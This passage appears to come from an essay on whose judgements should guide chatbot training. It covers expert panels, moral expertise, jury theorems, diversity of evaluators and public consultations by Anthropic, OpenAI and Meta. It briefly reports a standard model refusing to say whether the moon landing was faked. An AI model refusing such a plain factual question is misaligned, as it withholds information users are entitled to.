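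Another remedy is a larger panel. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) covers simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, each rated by eight to ten experts. On four of the five scales, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26, while the panel's average had a reliability of 0.79 to 0.84. The figures for the average are approximate because different experts rated different sessions. A larger panel makes the average more reliable, but if the experts hold rival philosophies of care, that average will be a compromise between them.

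Experts also tend to find the same cases hard as everyone else. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), specialists classified 20 texts, half of which had produced little disagreement among AI models and half a great deal. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the easy texts and 60% on the contested ones. Agreement among the other human coders fell by a similar amount. The test was small, but it suggests that experts hired to settle cases that divided a developer's crowdworkers may also disagree about them.

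### Whether anyone is an expert in ethics

A medical degree is of little use in deciding whether a chatbot should help someone write a cruel but truthful letter to a parent. If anyone has expertise on that question, it might be people who study ethics. Many mid-twentieth-century philosophers denied that ethicists have such expertise. C. D. Broad held that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks.

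Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that moral codes have gaps and conflicts, so living well takes more than the will to follow one. People must also gather the facts, decide which ones matter, combine them with their moral principles and watch for bias in their own favour. Someone who knows the moral concepts, can spot a bad argument and has time to think should therefore reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without those advantages. A crowdworker with a queue of comparisons to finish has very little time to think, so Singer's argument gives a developer some reason to prefer a panel of ethicists.

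Choosing the panel is difficult. Michael Cholbi's *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007) argues that people who are not moral experts have no good way to identify those who are. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but no later event will show whether a utilitarian or a Kantian was right about telling a kind lie, and the two may have equally good degrees and publications. A developer that picks the ethicist whose answers it likes is again selecting evaluators who agree with it.

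Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a person who takes an expert's word for what is right may do the right thing without understanding why, and that this understanding matters. Her objection counts for less in choosing evaluators, because a chatbot can pass on the ethicist's reasons along with the conclusion and let the user assess them.

Singer's argument also suggests a test. If training improves moral judgement, philosophers should be better than other people at ignoring irrelevant details, such as which of two cases they read first. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) by giving moral puzzles in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some of the puzzles were versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people by killing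 one, either by pulling a switch or by pushing someone into the trolley's path.

The order in which people judged the cases influenced all the groups to a similar degree. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as worse when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. Some philosophers seem to have adjusted this principle to fit the cases they had just judged, instead of using it to judge them.

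Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this in 2015 with *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They also varied the wording, describing the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were again no more resistant than other academics. Making people wait and think about other ways of describing the case did not help, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue did no better.

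These results count against using ethicists' quick verdicts as training data. They count less against Singer's view, because the expert he describes gathers facts and argues at length about a real problem. The evidence on quick verdicts is also mixed. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later experiment on five biases, found that ethicists were subject to some of them but did slightly better than lay people in some cases.

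In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice on dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

The word "perceived" in the title matters because, if Cholbi is right that lay people can't reliably recognise moral expertise, their ratings show only which advice they found more convincing. Training a chatbot on human preferences rewards it for being convincing. Chi and colleagues' participants missed much of what the clinical annotators saw in a supportive answer, and readers of moral advice may also miss much of what an expert would see. Newer models would probably get even higher ratings, but that would not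 establish whether their advice was better.

### How cautious a health answer should be

Many of the questions that developers send to domain experts also contain a moral question. Consider a user who describes a tightness in the chest and asks whether to go to hospital. Let $p$ be the probability that someone with these symptoms needs urgent treatment, $h$ the harm of missing an emergency, and $c$ the cost of a needless trip. Advising the trip does more good than harm, on average, if

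$$p \times h > (1-p) \times c$$

If one in 200 users with particular symptoms needs urgent treatment, the chatbot should recommend going to hospital whenever a missed emergency is more than 199 times as bad as a wasted trip. Cardiologists can estimate the risk, but deciding whether a missed emergency is that much worse means weighing one person's life against many people's time, money and worry. Two cardiologists who agree on the risk could reasonably disagree about that.

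Coyne argues that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, a developer should not treat evaluators' answers as evidence. On that view, a panel of physicians has authority on how probable an outcome is, but not on how to weigh one outcome against another. Yet physicians' rubrics routinely include both kinds of judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench's shared criteria, and by majority vote about 70% were normative rather than factual or procedural, though the models agreed only moderately about which ones. OpenAI listed differences in risk tolerance among the reasons its physicians disagreed. The points attached to each criterion are a further value judgement, because a physician who gives more points for urging a hospital visit than for avoiding needless alarm is treating caution as more important.

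A defender of expert panels can reply that physicians know how serious outcomes are as well as how likely they are. Most lay people know little about what recovery from a heart attack involves, or how often an unnecessary test leads to a harmful procedure. Much of their apparent disagreement with physicians over values may therefore come from not knowing the consequences. The psychiatrist who worried about people closing the chat was pointing to a consequence of this kind, that an overly careful answer can drive away the person it was meant to protect.

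The reply is a good reason to give physicians' views on the trade-off strong weight, but not to let them make the final decision. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists all knew the stakes and still weighed them differently from one another. A patient also knows better than a cardiologist what it means to lose a day's pay or find childcare at midnight.

A developer could ask the panel to estimate the consequences of each policy and let others choose between them. With the figures above, the cardiologists might report that sending 10,000 such users to hospital would catch 50 emergencies and cause 9,950 needless trips. They could then estimate the same outcomes for a chatbot that first asked two more questions.

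## Many differing evaluators as a source of knowledge

The simplest argument for choosing evaluators who differ from one another is that they make different mistakes and notice different harms. Together they may therefore find better norms than a group of similar people would, even a very able one. For example, cardiologists who estimate what happens when a chatbot sends 10,000 people to hospital may all overlook the same harm, perhaps because none of them has ever waited until morning for a bus home or put off treatment for fear of the bill. Someone who has could easily point it out.

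Conitzer and colleagues expect varied input to give more accurate feedback on questions of truthfulness, and they think a varied group is less likely to miss something important. These claims need separate arguments. A group becomes more accurate when its members' errors cancel out, which requires many members. One person may be enough to notice a hidden harm, provided that others listen.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

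The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability $p$, which is more than one half. Their errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong tells you nothing about the next. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. For an odd number of members $n$, that chance is

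$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the members are right.

Suppose five pharmacists judge whether a chatbot's answer about two medicines leaves out a dangerous interaction, and each is right 80% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time. If 101 lay evaluators judge the answer instead, and each is right only 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. About 60 lay evaluators would be enough to match the pharmacists.

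The comparison also assumes that the developer can identify evaluators who are right 80% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives one reason to prefer large, inclusive groups: any sign of competence that an organiser relies on could mislead. This problem matters little with pharmacists, whose training is easy to check, but more with moral questions, where people disagree about who the experts are.

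### Errors that evaluators share

Condorcet's result depends heavily on independence, which evaluators can lack even if they never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops people from influencing one another's votes, but their errors will still be correlated if they have the same evidence, concepts or distractions. Evaluators working alone at home read the same instructions and the same two answers. If a confident tone makes a wrong answer look right, many of them will choose it.

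A correlation $\rho$ measures how far errors go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. A common approximation converts $n$ correlated judgements into an effective number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of just 0.1 between pairs of evaluators, the 101 lay evaluators are equivalent to 101/11, or about nine, independent judges, whose majority is right about 73% of the time. This figure is approximate because the pairwise correlation does not fully determine how often the whole group is wrong. But the crowd has clearly lost its advantage over the five pharmacists, who would be right 80% of the time even if they shared every error and so counted as one person.

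Recruiting more people of the same kind hardly helps, because their effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is ten. Recruiting people who make different mistakes helps much more. If a more varied pool lowered the correlation to 0.02, the same number of evaluators would be equivalent to about 34 independent judges, and their majority would be right about 88% of the time.

Diversity here means that evaluators have different sources of error, even if they are equally accurate. But choosing evaluators for variety can lower accuracy. If members of the more varied pool were each right 55% of the time instead of 60%, their majority would be right about 72% of the time, slightly worse than the narrow crowd. A developer would need to measure both how accurate the evaluators are and how correlated their errors are to know whether the added variety had helped.

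A larger pool of evaluators would also do more good when each person gathers new evidence than when everyone interprets the same evidence. People who rank the same two answers are like doctors who all read the same scan. An audit in which each person questions the chatbot about their own work or family is closer to doctors each running their own test on a patient.

### When most people are wrong

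By Condorcet's arithmetic, majority voting also reduces accuracy when each evaluator is wrong more often than right. If 101 independent evaluators are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only about 2% of the time, so the developer would do far better to pick one of them at random.

Some questions mislead most people, even careful evaluators. Chi and colleagues' lay evaluators, for instance, missed many of the chatbot's endorsements of users' accounts, even when their judgments were combined by majority vote. If a warm tone hides an endorsement from most readers, asking more readers makes the majority more likely to miss it.

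Suppose that three-quarters of a developer's questions are straightforward, and each evaluator gets them right 70% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each evaluator gets them right 30% of the time. Average accuracy is 60%, as it was for the lay evaluators judging medicines. A crowd of 101 would get almost every straightforward question right and almost every misleading one wrong, for a total of 75%, and a crowd of a million would do no better. A developer that knew only the average accuracy could easily expect the crowd of 101 to get 98% of the questions right.

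Discussion might help evaluators answer some of the misleading questions correctly. When people share what they know, their judgements become more alike, but each judgement also draws on more information. However, the group may share a misleading impression and follow whoever spoke first. Varied groups have more to gain from discussion because their members have more to tell each other.

### Ratings on a scale

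Evaluators often give scores instead of votes, and there is an exact formula for how the error of their average relates to their differences. If the true value is $\theta$, the ratings are $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and their average is $c$, then

$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

In words, the crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their ratings.

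Suppose an answer's true harmfulness is 6 on a ten-point scale, and three evaluators rate it 3, 5 and 7. Their average is 5, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, which average 3.67. The ratings differ from their average by 2, 0 and 2, which gives a variance of 2.67. Subtracting this variance from the average individual squared error leaves 1, which equals the crowd's squared error.

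The social scientist Scott Page popularised this identity as the "diversity prediction theorem". It guarantees that a crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, but more diversity does not necessarily mean less error. If the three ratings were 1, 5 and 6, their variance would rise to 4.67, but the crowd's squared error would also rise, from 1 to 4. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises Page for saying in a lecture that a large collective error requires low diversity, when it requires only that the average individual error be much larger than the diversity. Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets this right in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, which warns against simply choosing the people who differ most.

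The identity does help explain why a less accurate evaluator can be more useful. Suppose the developer can add one more person to the group that gave ratings of 3, 5 and 7, when the true value is 6. Someone who would rate the answer 5 is only one point off, but would leave the average at 5. Adding someone who would rate it 9 would bring the average to exactly 6, even though that person is three points off, as far as anyone in the group. A screening test for individual accuracy would therefore choose the wrong candidate. However, the developer can see this only because it knows the true value.

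### Can diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". The members of their groups take turns improving a solution rather than voting, with each starting where the last one got stuck, until nobody can improve it further.

This example is adapted from Romaniega, with editors and drafts in place of his abstract symbols. Four possible drafts of a rule for a chatbot, A, B, C and D, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ana can turn A into B and C into D, but can't improve B. Ben can only turn B into C, and Cleo can only turn A into B. If each draft is equally likely as a starting point, Ana's results average 0.75, and Ben's and Cleo's about 0.69. Ana is the best editor, but ten Anas working together would still get stuck at B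 if they started from A or B. Ana, Ben and Cleo together always reach D.

Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough group of problem solvers drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a still larger draw. All solvers must value the possible solutions in the same way, and there must be a single best solution. No solver may ever make a solution worse, but each must sometimes fail to reach the best one. At least one solver must be able to change any solution that falls short of the best. One solver must do better on average than any other, and the organiser must be able to draw unlimited copies of each solver.

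Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued that the theorem comes close to restating its assumptions. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Choosing the best fifty from 10,000 rolls almost certainly produces fifty copies of the same solver. The assumptions guarantee that the six together always succeed and that any one of them sometimes fails. Thompson concluded that the theorem does not apply to hiring, because an employer can't clone its applicants.

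She also found that the theorem was false as published. If drafts B and C are equally good, one editor might turn B into C while another turns C back into B. Someone can then always make a change, as the theorem requires, but the draft never gets better.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's mathematical criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, and that she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. He thought a tie-breaking rule would fix the problem of equal drafts. Romaniega answers that such a rule picks B or C, when the problem is that nobody can get from either to D. The theorem holds if someone can always make a real improvement, but that assumes even more of the conclusion. Thompson and Romaniega seem to be right about the theorem.

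That doesn't make the idea behind it wrong. In Romaniega's example, a group without the best solver can outperform that solver by his own measure, although he says it can't. Ben and Cleo together can bring A or B as far as C, so their results average about 0.81, compared with 0.75 for Ana. Two weaker editors can beat a stronger one if they get stuck in different places. No theorem can settle whether real groups of people are like this.

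Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched for the highest value among 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each using its own list of three step lengths. Ten solvers chosen at random outperformed the ten best out of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. On Hong and Page's measure of how much the members' lists differed, one random group scored 131 out of a possible 135, and the group of the ten best solvers scored 120. When Thompson chose groups with the maximum score, all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

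Kuehn accepted that randomness was important, while the philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). The measure of diversity compares lists position by position, so it treats the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both solvers take the same three steps in the same repeating order. Thompson's result may therefore be evidence against the measure more than against the value of diversity.

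*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) gives a plausible explanation for why random groups can outperform groups of the best solvers. The best solvers often use similar methods, so they tend to get stuck at the same points, while a varied group searches in many directions. Variety helps most when a problem has many solutions that look good until someone finds a better one, and when there are many possible ways to search.

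The best choice of evaluators also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating quantities, while ability mattered more for hard technical problems. *The more the merrier?* (2018) suggests that large groups may not be the best choice for complex problems when it is hard to show that an answer is right. A developer could therefore reasonably ask a varied group how users will react to an answer, and a few pharmacists whether the dose in it is safe.

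The people in Hong and Page's model also build on each other's work, which evaluators who rank answers alone don't do. So the model fits a group drafting a constitution or revising a rubric together much better than it fits the usual collection of preference data.

### What people see from where they stand

Another argument for variety comes from standpoint epistemology, the view in philosophy that people's social position affects what they can know. For this reason, Coyne puts diversity first when choosing evaluators to spot harms. He adds that excluding a group from these judgements can also be an injustice to its members as people who know things.

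Suppose a user asks how to stop worrying when a partner comes home late, and the chatbot suggests sharing phone locations. Most evaluators would find this practical, but one who has lived with a controlling partner might see at once how such a partner could use it to track the other person.

Suppose one adult in fifty has had an experience that helps them recognise a particular danger. A random pool of 50 people has a 36% chance of including nobody with that experience, and a pool that matches the population exactly includes one. If people with the experience notice the danger half the time, five of them judging independently have about a 97% chance that at least one will notice it. A developer looking for harms should therefore include several people from each of many exposed groups, even though the pool wouldn't be representative of the general population.

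*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (2018) warns against applying conclusions about one kind of diversity to another. It distinguishes a representative mix from the "egalitarian" diversity in Hong and Page's model, and notes that the reasons for valuing each often differ. A company could recruit evaluators who perfectly represent the public and still have only one who recognises the danger of sharing a location.

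Recruiting five such people achieves little if the developer takes a majority vote, which they would lose by 45 to 5. Coyne counts averaging away such judgements as another case of self-defeat. The developer would do better to ask the five to write down what they noticed. Once someone explains the danger of sharing a location, the other 45 can usually see it too, and can say if they think the fear is exaggerated.

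They should have that chance, because experience doesn't make people infallible. Two people who have both lived with controlling partners may disagree about the chatbot's advice, and one of them may see a threat where there is none. The developer also has to find people with the relevant experience, and knowing someone's age or sex may not help much. Some people at risk can't serve as evaluators. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children, whom somebody else might have to represent.

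### Whether there is a right answer

All these arguments require that evaluators can be right or wrong. Condorcet's voters choose between a correct option and an incorrect one, and the formula for ratings contains a true value. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2020) call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. Even the argument from social position requires a real harm for evaluators to notice.

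Hong and Page's model also assumes that everyone values solutions in the same way. If Ana thinks draft B is better than C and Ben thinks the opposite, each will keep undoing the other's changes. Romaniega thinks the assumption suits technical problems better than political ones. He cites the philosopher John Rawls, who expected reasonable people to disagree about what makes a good life, and Gerald Gaus, who thought they would disagree about justice as well.

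A defender of varied evaluator pools can reply that the theorems require only a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on who votes or how, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This standard need not be a universal moral truth, and a convention that a society has already settled could supply it. Often the real problem is that vague instructions leave evaluators answering different questions, so they can't converge on the truth.

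Evaluators could also report which answer is better for them personally. Each person's report may be correct or incorrect, and under suitable conditions a majority vote will tend to find the option that is better for most people. But the vote ignores how much each person gains or loses, so a joke that mildly amuses sixty people and humiliates forty would win.

The assumption that there is a right answer is most plausible for norms about accuracy and consequences. For example, a chatbot's answer either omits a dangerous drug interaction or it doesn't, and it either leaves most readers with a false belief or it doesn't. The developer can check at least some of these judgements later. There is also a right answer to whether most members of a church would find a joke offensive, but the proportions in the pool of evaluators matter for that question because it is about how many people hold a view.

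Some moral norms seem close to settled. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that knowingly helped a man track down a former wife who was hiding from him, and most people would call the opposite view a mistake, whatever they think about moral truth. Varied evaluators help more with recognising when the norm applies than with establishing it, because the man's request may look like an innocent question about phone settings.

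The assumption that evaluators are right more than half the time is much harder to defend for norms about how to weigh one good against another, such as candour against comfort, or about whether a chatbot should take sides on a universal basic income. (Whether a basic income reduces employment is a factual question, which more knowledge would help answer.) There may be right answers about these norms, but a developer has no independent way to check whether its evaluators usually find them. If they are wrong more often than right, a larger crowd will do worse than a small one. If 60 evaluators out of 101 prefer candour, the developer has learned how common that preference is in its pool. The vote can't show that those 60 people know better than the other 41, so any right they have to decide the matter would have to come from their standing as members of the public.

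## A representative sample of the public as the deciding body

A developer still has to choose between candour and comfort, even when no vote can show which is better. A town faces the same problem when it decides what time its bars must close. A sleep researcher knows more than the residents about what noise does to people, and a bar owner knows more about what the bars earn. Most people would object if either set the hour alone, because the residents live with the result and reasonably disagree about how to weigh a quiet night against a lively one. The residents have standing, which here means a claim to a say that doesn't depend on how well they judge.

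A similar argument applies to AI. A company's default on religious jokes, or on how blunt to be with a grieving user, affects many people. Reasonable people disagree about such defaults, and more evidence wouldn't resolve the disagreement. If the company's staff choose the defaults, they place their own judgement above that of their equals on the question. Giving everyone an equal say would avoid this. Hundreds of millions of people can't discuss a document together, so some advocates propose a random sample, which at least gives everyone the same chance of taking part.

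The argument doesn't extend to whether two medicines are safe together. There, a pharmacist can show that the public is wrong.

### Authority and selection by lot

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues against rule by experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing the correct answer doesn't by itself give anyone the right to impose it. Reasonable people also disagree about who the experts are, so they can't all accept an expert's claim to rule.

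Estlund, however, doesn't think fairness is enough. If it were, the town could toss a coin to decide when its bars close, since a coin favours nobody. He argues that a decision has authority only if its procedure tends to do better than chance and every reasonable point of view could accept that it does. On this account, the public's standing isn't enough to justify a public panel. A thousand people who click through answers they don't understand would be fair only in the way that a coin is fair, so they also need information and time to use it.

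Alexander Guerrero's *Against Elections* (2014) argues that elections keep politicians honest only if voters can tell what they are doing. On complicated subjects most voters can't, while industries with money at stake can. Guerrero proposes replacing the elected legislature with a separate assembly for each subject, made up of about 300 people chosen by lottery. Members would serve for three years, with a third of them leaving each year. They would hear from experts, consult the public, debate and then vote. Members would have no campaigns to fund, and companies couldn't know in advance whose favour to seek.

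An assembly of this kind could consider a subject such as emotional dependence on chatbots. But Guerrero's assemblies make law, and the industries they regulate can't dismiss them. A developer that runs its own panel chooses the questions, the experts and how long the panel serves, and any of these choices could influence the result.

### Himmelreich's objections

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the demand that more people take a direct part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that the case for this is weak because AI systems mostly don't have the kind of power that needs democratic legitimacy. He adds that wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators, and that it takes time and money and can burden some people unfairly. The public can also have moral blind spots, and he thinks participation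 is the wrong remedy for many of the injustices that lead people to ask for it. For example, an algorithm that unfairly refuses loans to one ethnic group would be no more just if the public had voted for it. Himmelreich would prefer to make the public agencies that govern AI more democratic.

Cost is a weak objection to using a random sample, because the rest of the public doesn't have to do the work. Paying a thousand people for a few days need not cost much more than collecting ordinary preference data.

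His point about power is harder to answer. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's manners can switch to another one more easily than someone who dislikes a law can move to another country. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Seth Lazar answers this kind of argument by saying that whoever controls the systems through which people deal with one another has power over them, and must show a right to that power as well as use it well. Switching also doesn't help people who aren't users. For example, members of a small church can't escape a chatbot's jokes about them by closing their own accounts.

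Legislatures rarely decide how blunt a chatbot should be, and many people would be alarmed if they tried. On such questions, the realistic alternative to a public panel is usually the company's own staff. But Himmelreich seems right that a vote can't make an unjust algorithm just, so a panel would need limits on what it could approve, much as a bill of rights limits what a parliament can pass.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

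Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the experiment that *Collective Constitutional AI* describes. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the population on age, gender, income and region. The company's tools didn't allow them to match it on race.

The researchers also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They cited a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, and assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample too much. Excluding these people makes sense if the aim is to collect useful suggestions, but it's harder to square with respecting standing, because someone who has never read about chatbots may still have to deal with one when they ring their bank.

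The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants normally had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which cut down on nonsense and repetition. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

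The researchers then turned the statements into a constitution:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.
2. They ranked these by a score that rewards agreement across opinion groups, and took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution.
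3. They merged statements that overlapped, so that an idea wouldn't count for more just because several people had typed it.
4. They reworded each one as an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also more often described what a model should do, while Anthropic's tended to describe what to avoid.

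The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, which included age, religion and disability. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. Their ratings for harm differed by 22 points on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, which means one model would win about 53 of 100 comparisons. The paper labels this result inconsistently, so it isn't clear which model did better.

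The public model's answers to opinion polls were also two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' views than the standard model's, for every group from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model may have been doing what the public asked, since people can want a chatbot to keep out of politics rather than answer as they would. It was more forthcoming about facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer.

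This is fairly good evidence that a developer can train on public principles with little loss of performance. It is weaker evidence that the public's wishes shaped the model's behaviour, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. The selection rule also favoured statements on which the opinion groups agreed, although the argument from standing matters most where people disagree. Nobody asked the participants what a chatbot should do when two principles conflict, such as honesty and friendliness when a user shares a bad first novel.

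Coyne observes that the AI grader here extends the judgement of a representative body instead of the designers' own. That is true of the grading, but the researchers decided which statements to remove, how many to keep and how to word them. Anthropic also kept the final decision about its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

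### OpenAI's public consultations

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in gathering "democratic inputs" to AI, and said the results wouldn't bind its decisions for the time being. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said the company wanted to consider much broader public input.

The collective alignment study of August 2025 led to changes in OpenAI's Model Spec. Its participants were the roughly 1,000 people whose criteria became the *CoVal* dataset. Without reading the Spec, they ranked possible answers to prompts. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers as the Spec seemed to require. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty,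 humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements with the model were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's choices. The ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI accepts probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Where the Spec was vague, the ranker could have matched people's choices because of that training.

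OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in two ways. A researcher read people's preferences and drafted amendments, then used a model to check whether participants' written reasons supported them. Separately, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed amendments and tested which ones brought the ranker's rankings closer to participants' own. The automated method could handle more data but missed some subtleties. In one case, only the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's higher-ranking rules. It didn't check the final proposals with participants.

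One adopted change concerned political persuasion. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content about any politician, party or campaign if it is written for "an unspecified or broad audience", so ChatGPT may write a speech in favour of a named candidate. The change seems to have been a clarification, since the earlier wording already allowed general persuasive content, as quoted in *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI.

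OpenAI didn't adopt two more substantial requests, according to OwnYourAI and another business summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted the chatbot to produce more tailored political content, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI didn't object in principle, but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards. The October edition still bars political messages designed to manipulate particular people or groups, and allows erotica only in specific circumstances.

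OpenAI has a reasonable defence of these decisions. Participants judged each answer in isolation, and someone who reads one tailored letter can't see how ten million of them would affect an election. They also considered erotica without weighing children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. But OpenAI welcomed other judgements made in the same way. If such judgements are too weak to justify changing a rule, they also give little support to the rules participants agreed with.

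To test the *CoVal* criteria, Hitzig and colleagues later asked 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers from 31 countries to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on the criteria predicted both groups' choices about equally well, so the criteria captured more than the tastes of the people who wrote them. The scores predicted choices better when the gap between two answers was large.

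The full version of the dataset leaves a lot of room for individual views. Each criterion counts in proportion to

$$\bar{r}\times n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is its average rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rate a criterion, it has only twice the weight of one with the same average from a single person. This matters because participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so only the author rated each of those.

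The short version tends to favour the pool's dominant views and can drop others, as it did on basic income. Another prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. The full list includes a request for Islamic context on why people there accept the practice, and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short version omits both but includes a request for simple analogies. Many people in Senegal would probably have made a different choice about what to include.

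Participants in the project had no power over any model. The researchers present *CoVal* mainly as a diagnostic and research tool, and each published example carries a note that the criteria reflect the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

### Discussion and judged wisdom

Neither company's participants discussed their views with one another. Meta tried group discussion in October 2023, when it and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online forum on chatbots. Stanford calls the method a deliberative poll. People answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, ask experts questions and then answer the survey again, so organisers can see how opinions have changed.

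Majorities in all four countries said chatbots could draw on a user's past conversations, and could behave like humans, as long as people knew about it. Participants can express that kind of condition more easily in a discussion than by ranking four answers. But Meta had commissioned the forum and could still decide what to do with the results.

Discussion can also make a panel's views less representative of the public's. Suppose 40% of the population approve of humanlike chatbots, as do 40% of a representative panel. If two days of discussion raise the panel's support to 60%, the panel would approve something that most of the public does not. Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such a panel the final decision would require everyone else to defer to it blindly. She would use panels to inform public debate and leave the decision with the public as a whole.

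Other people might have changed their minds in the same way if they had spent two days on the subject, and Estlund's demand for a procedure that does better than chance gives some reason to prefer the informed 60%. But the company would be relying on a prediction of what an informed public would think, and most people have no way to check it.

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to build learning into the process. Their paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), supported by an OpenAI grant, introduces the moral graph. A chatbot first interviews each participant about a hard request, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. It asks what the participant would pay attention to there and records the answer on a card as a value. Participants then read stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and say whether that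 person has become wiser. When enough of them agree, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values that gain the most support this way rank highest.

The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans with three divisive prompts. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion, and nobody had to decide in advance that these women were experts.

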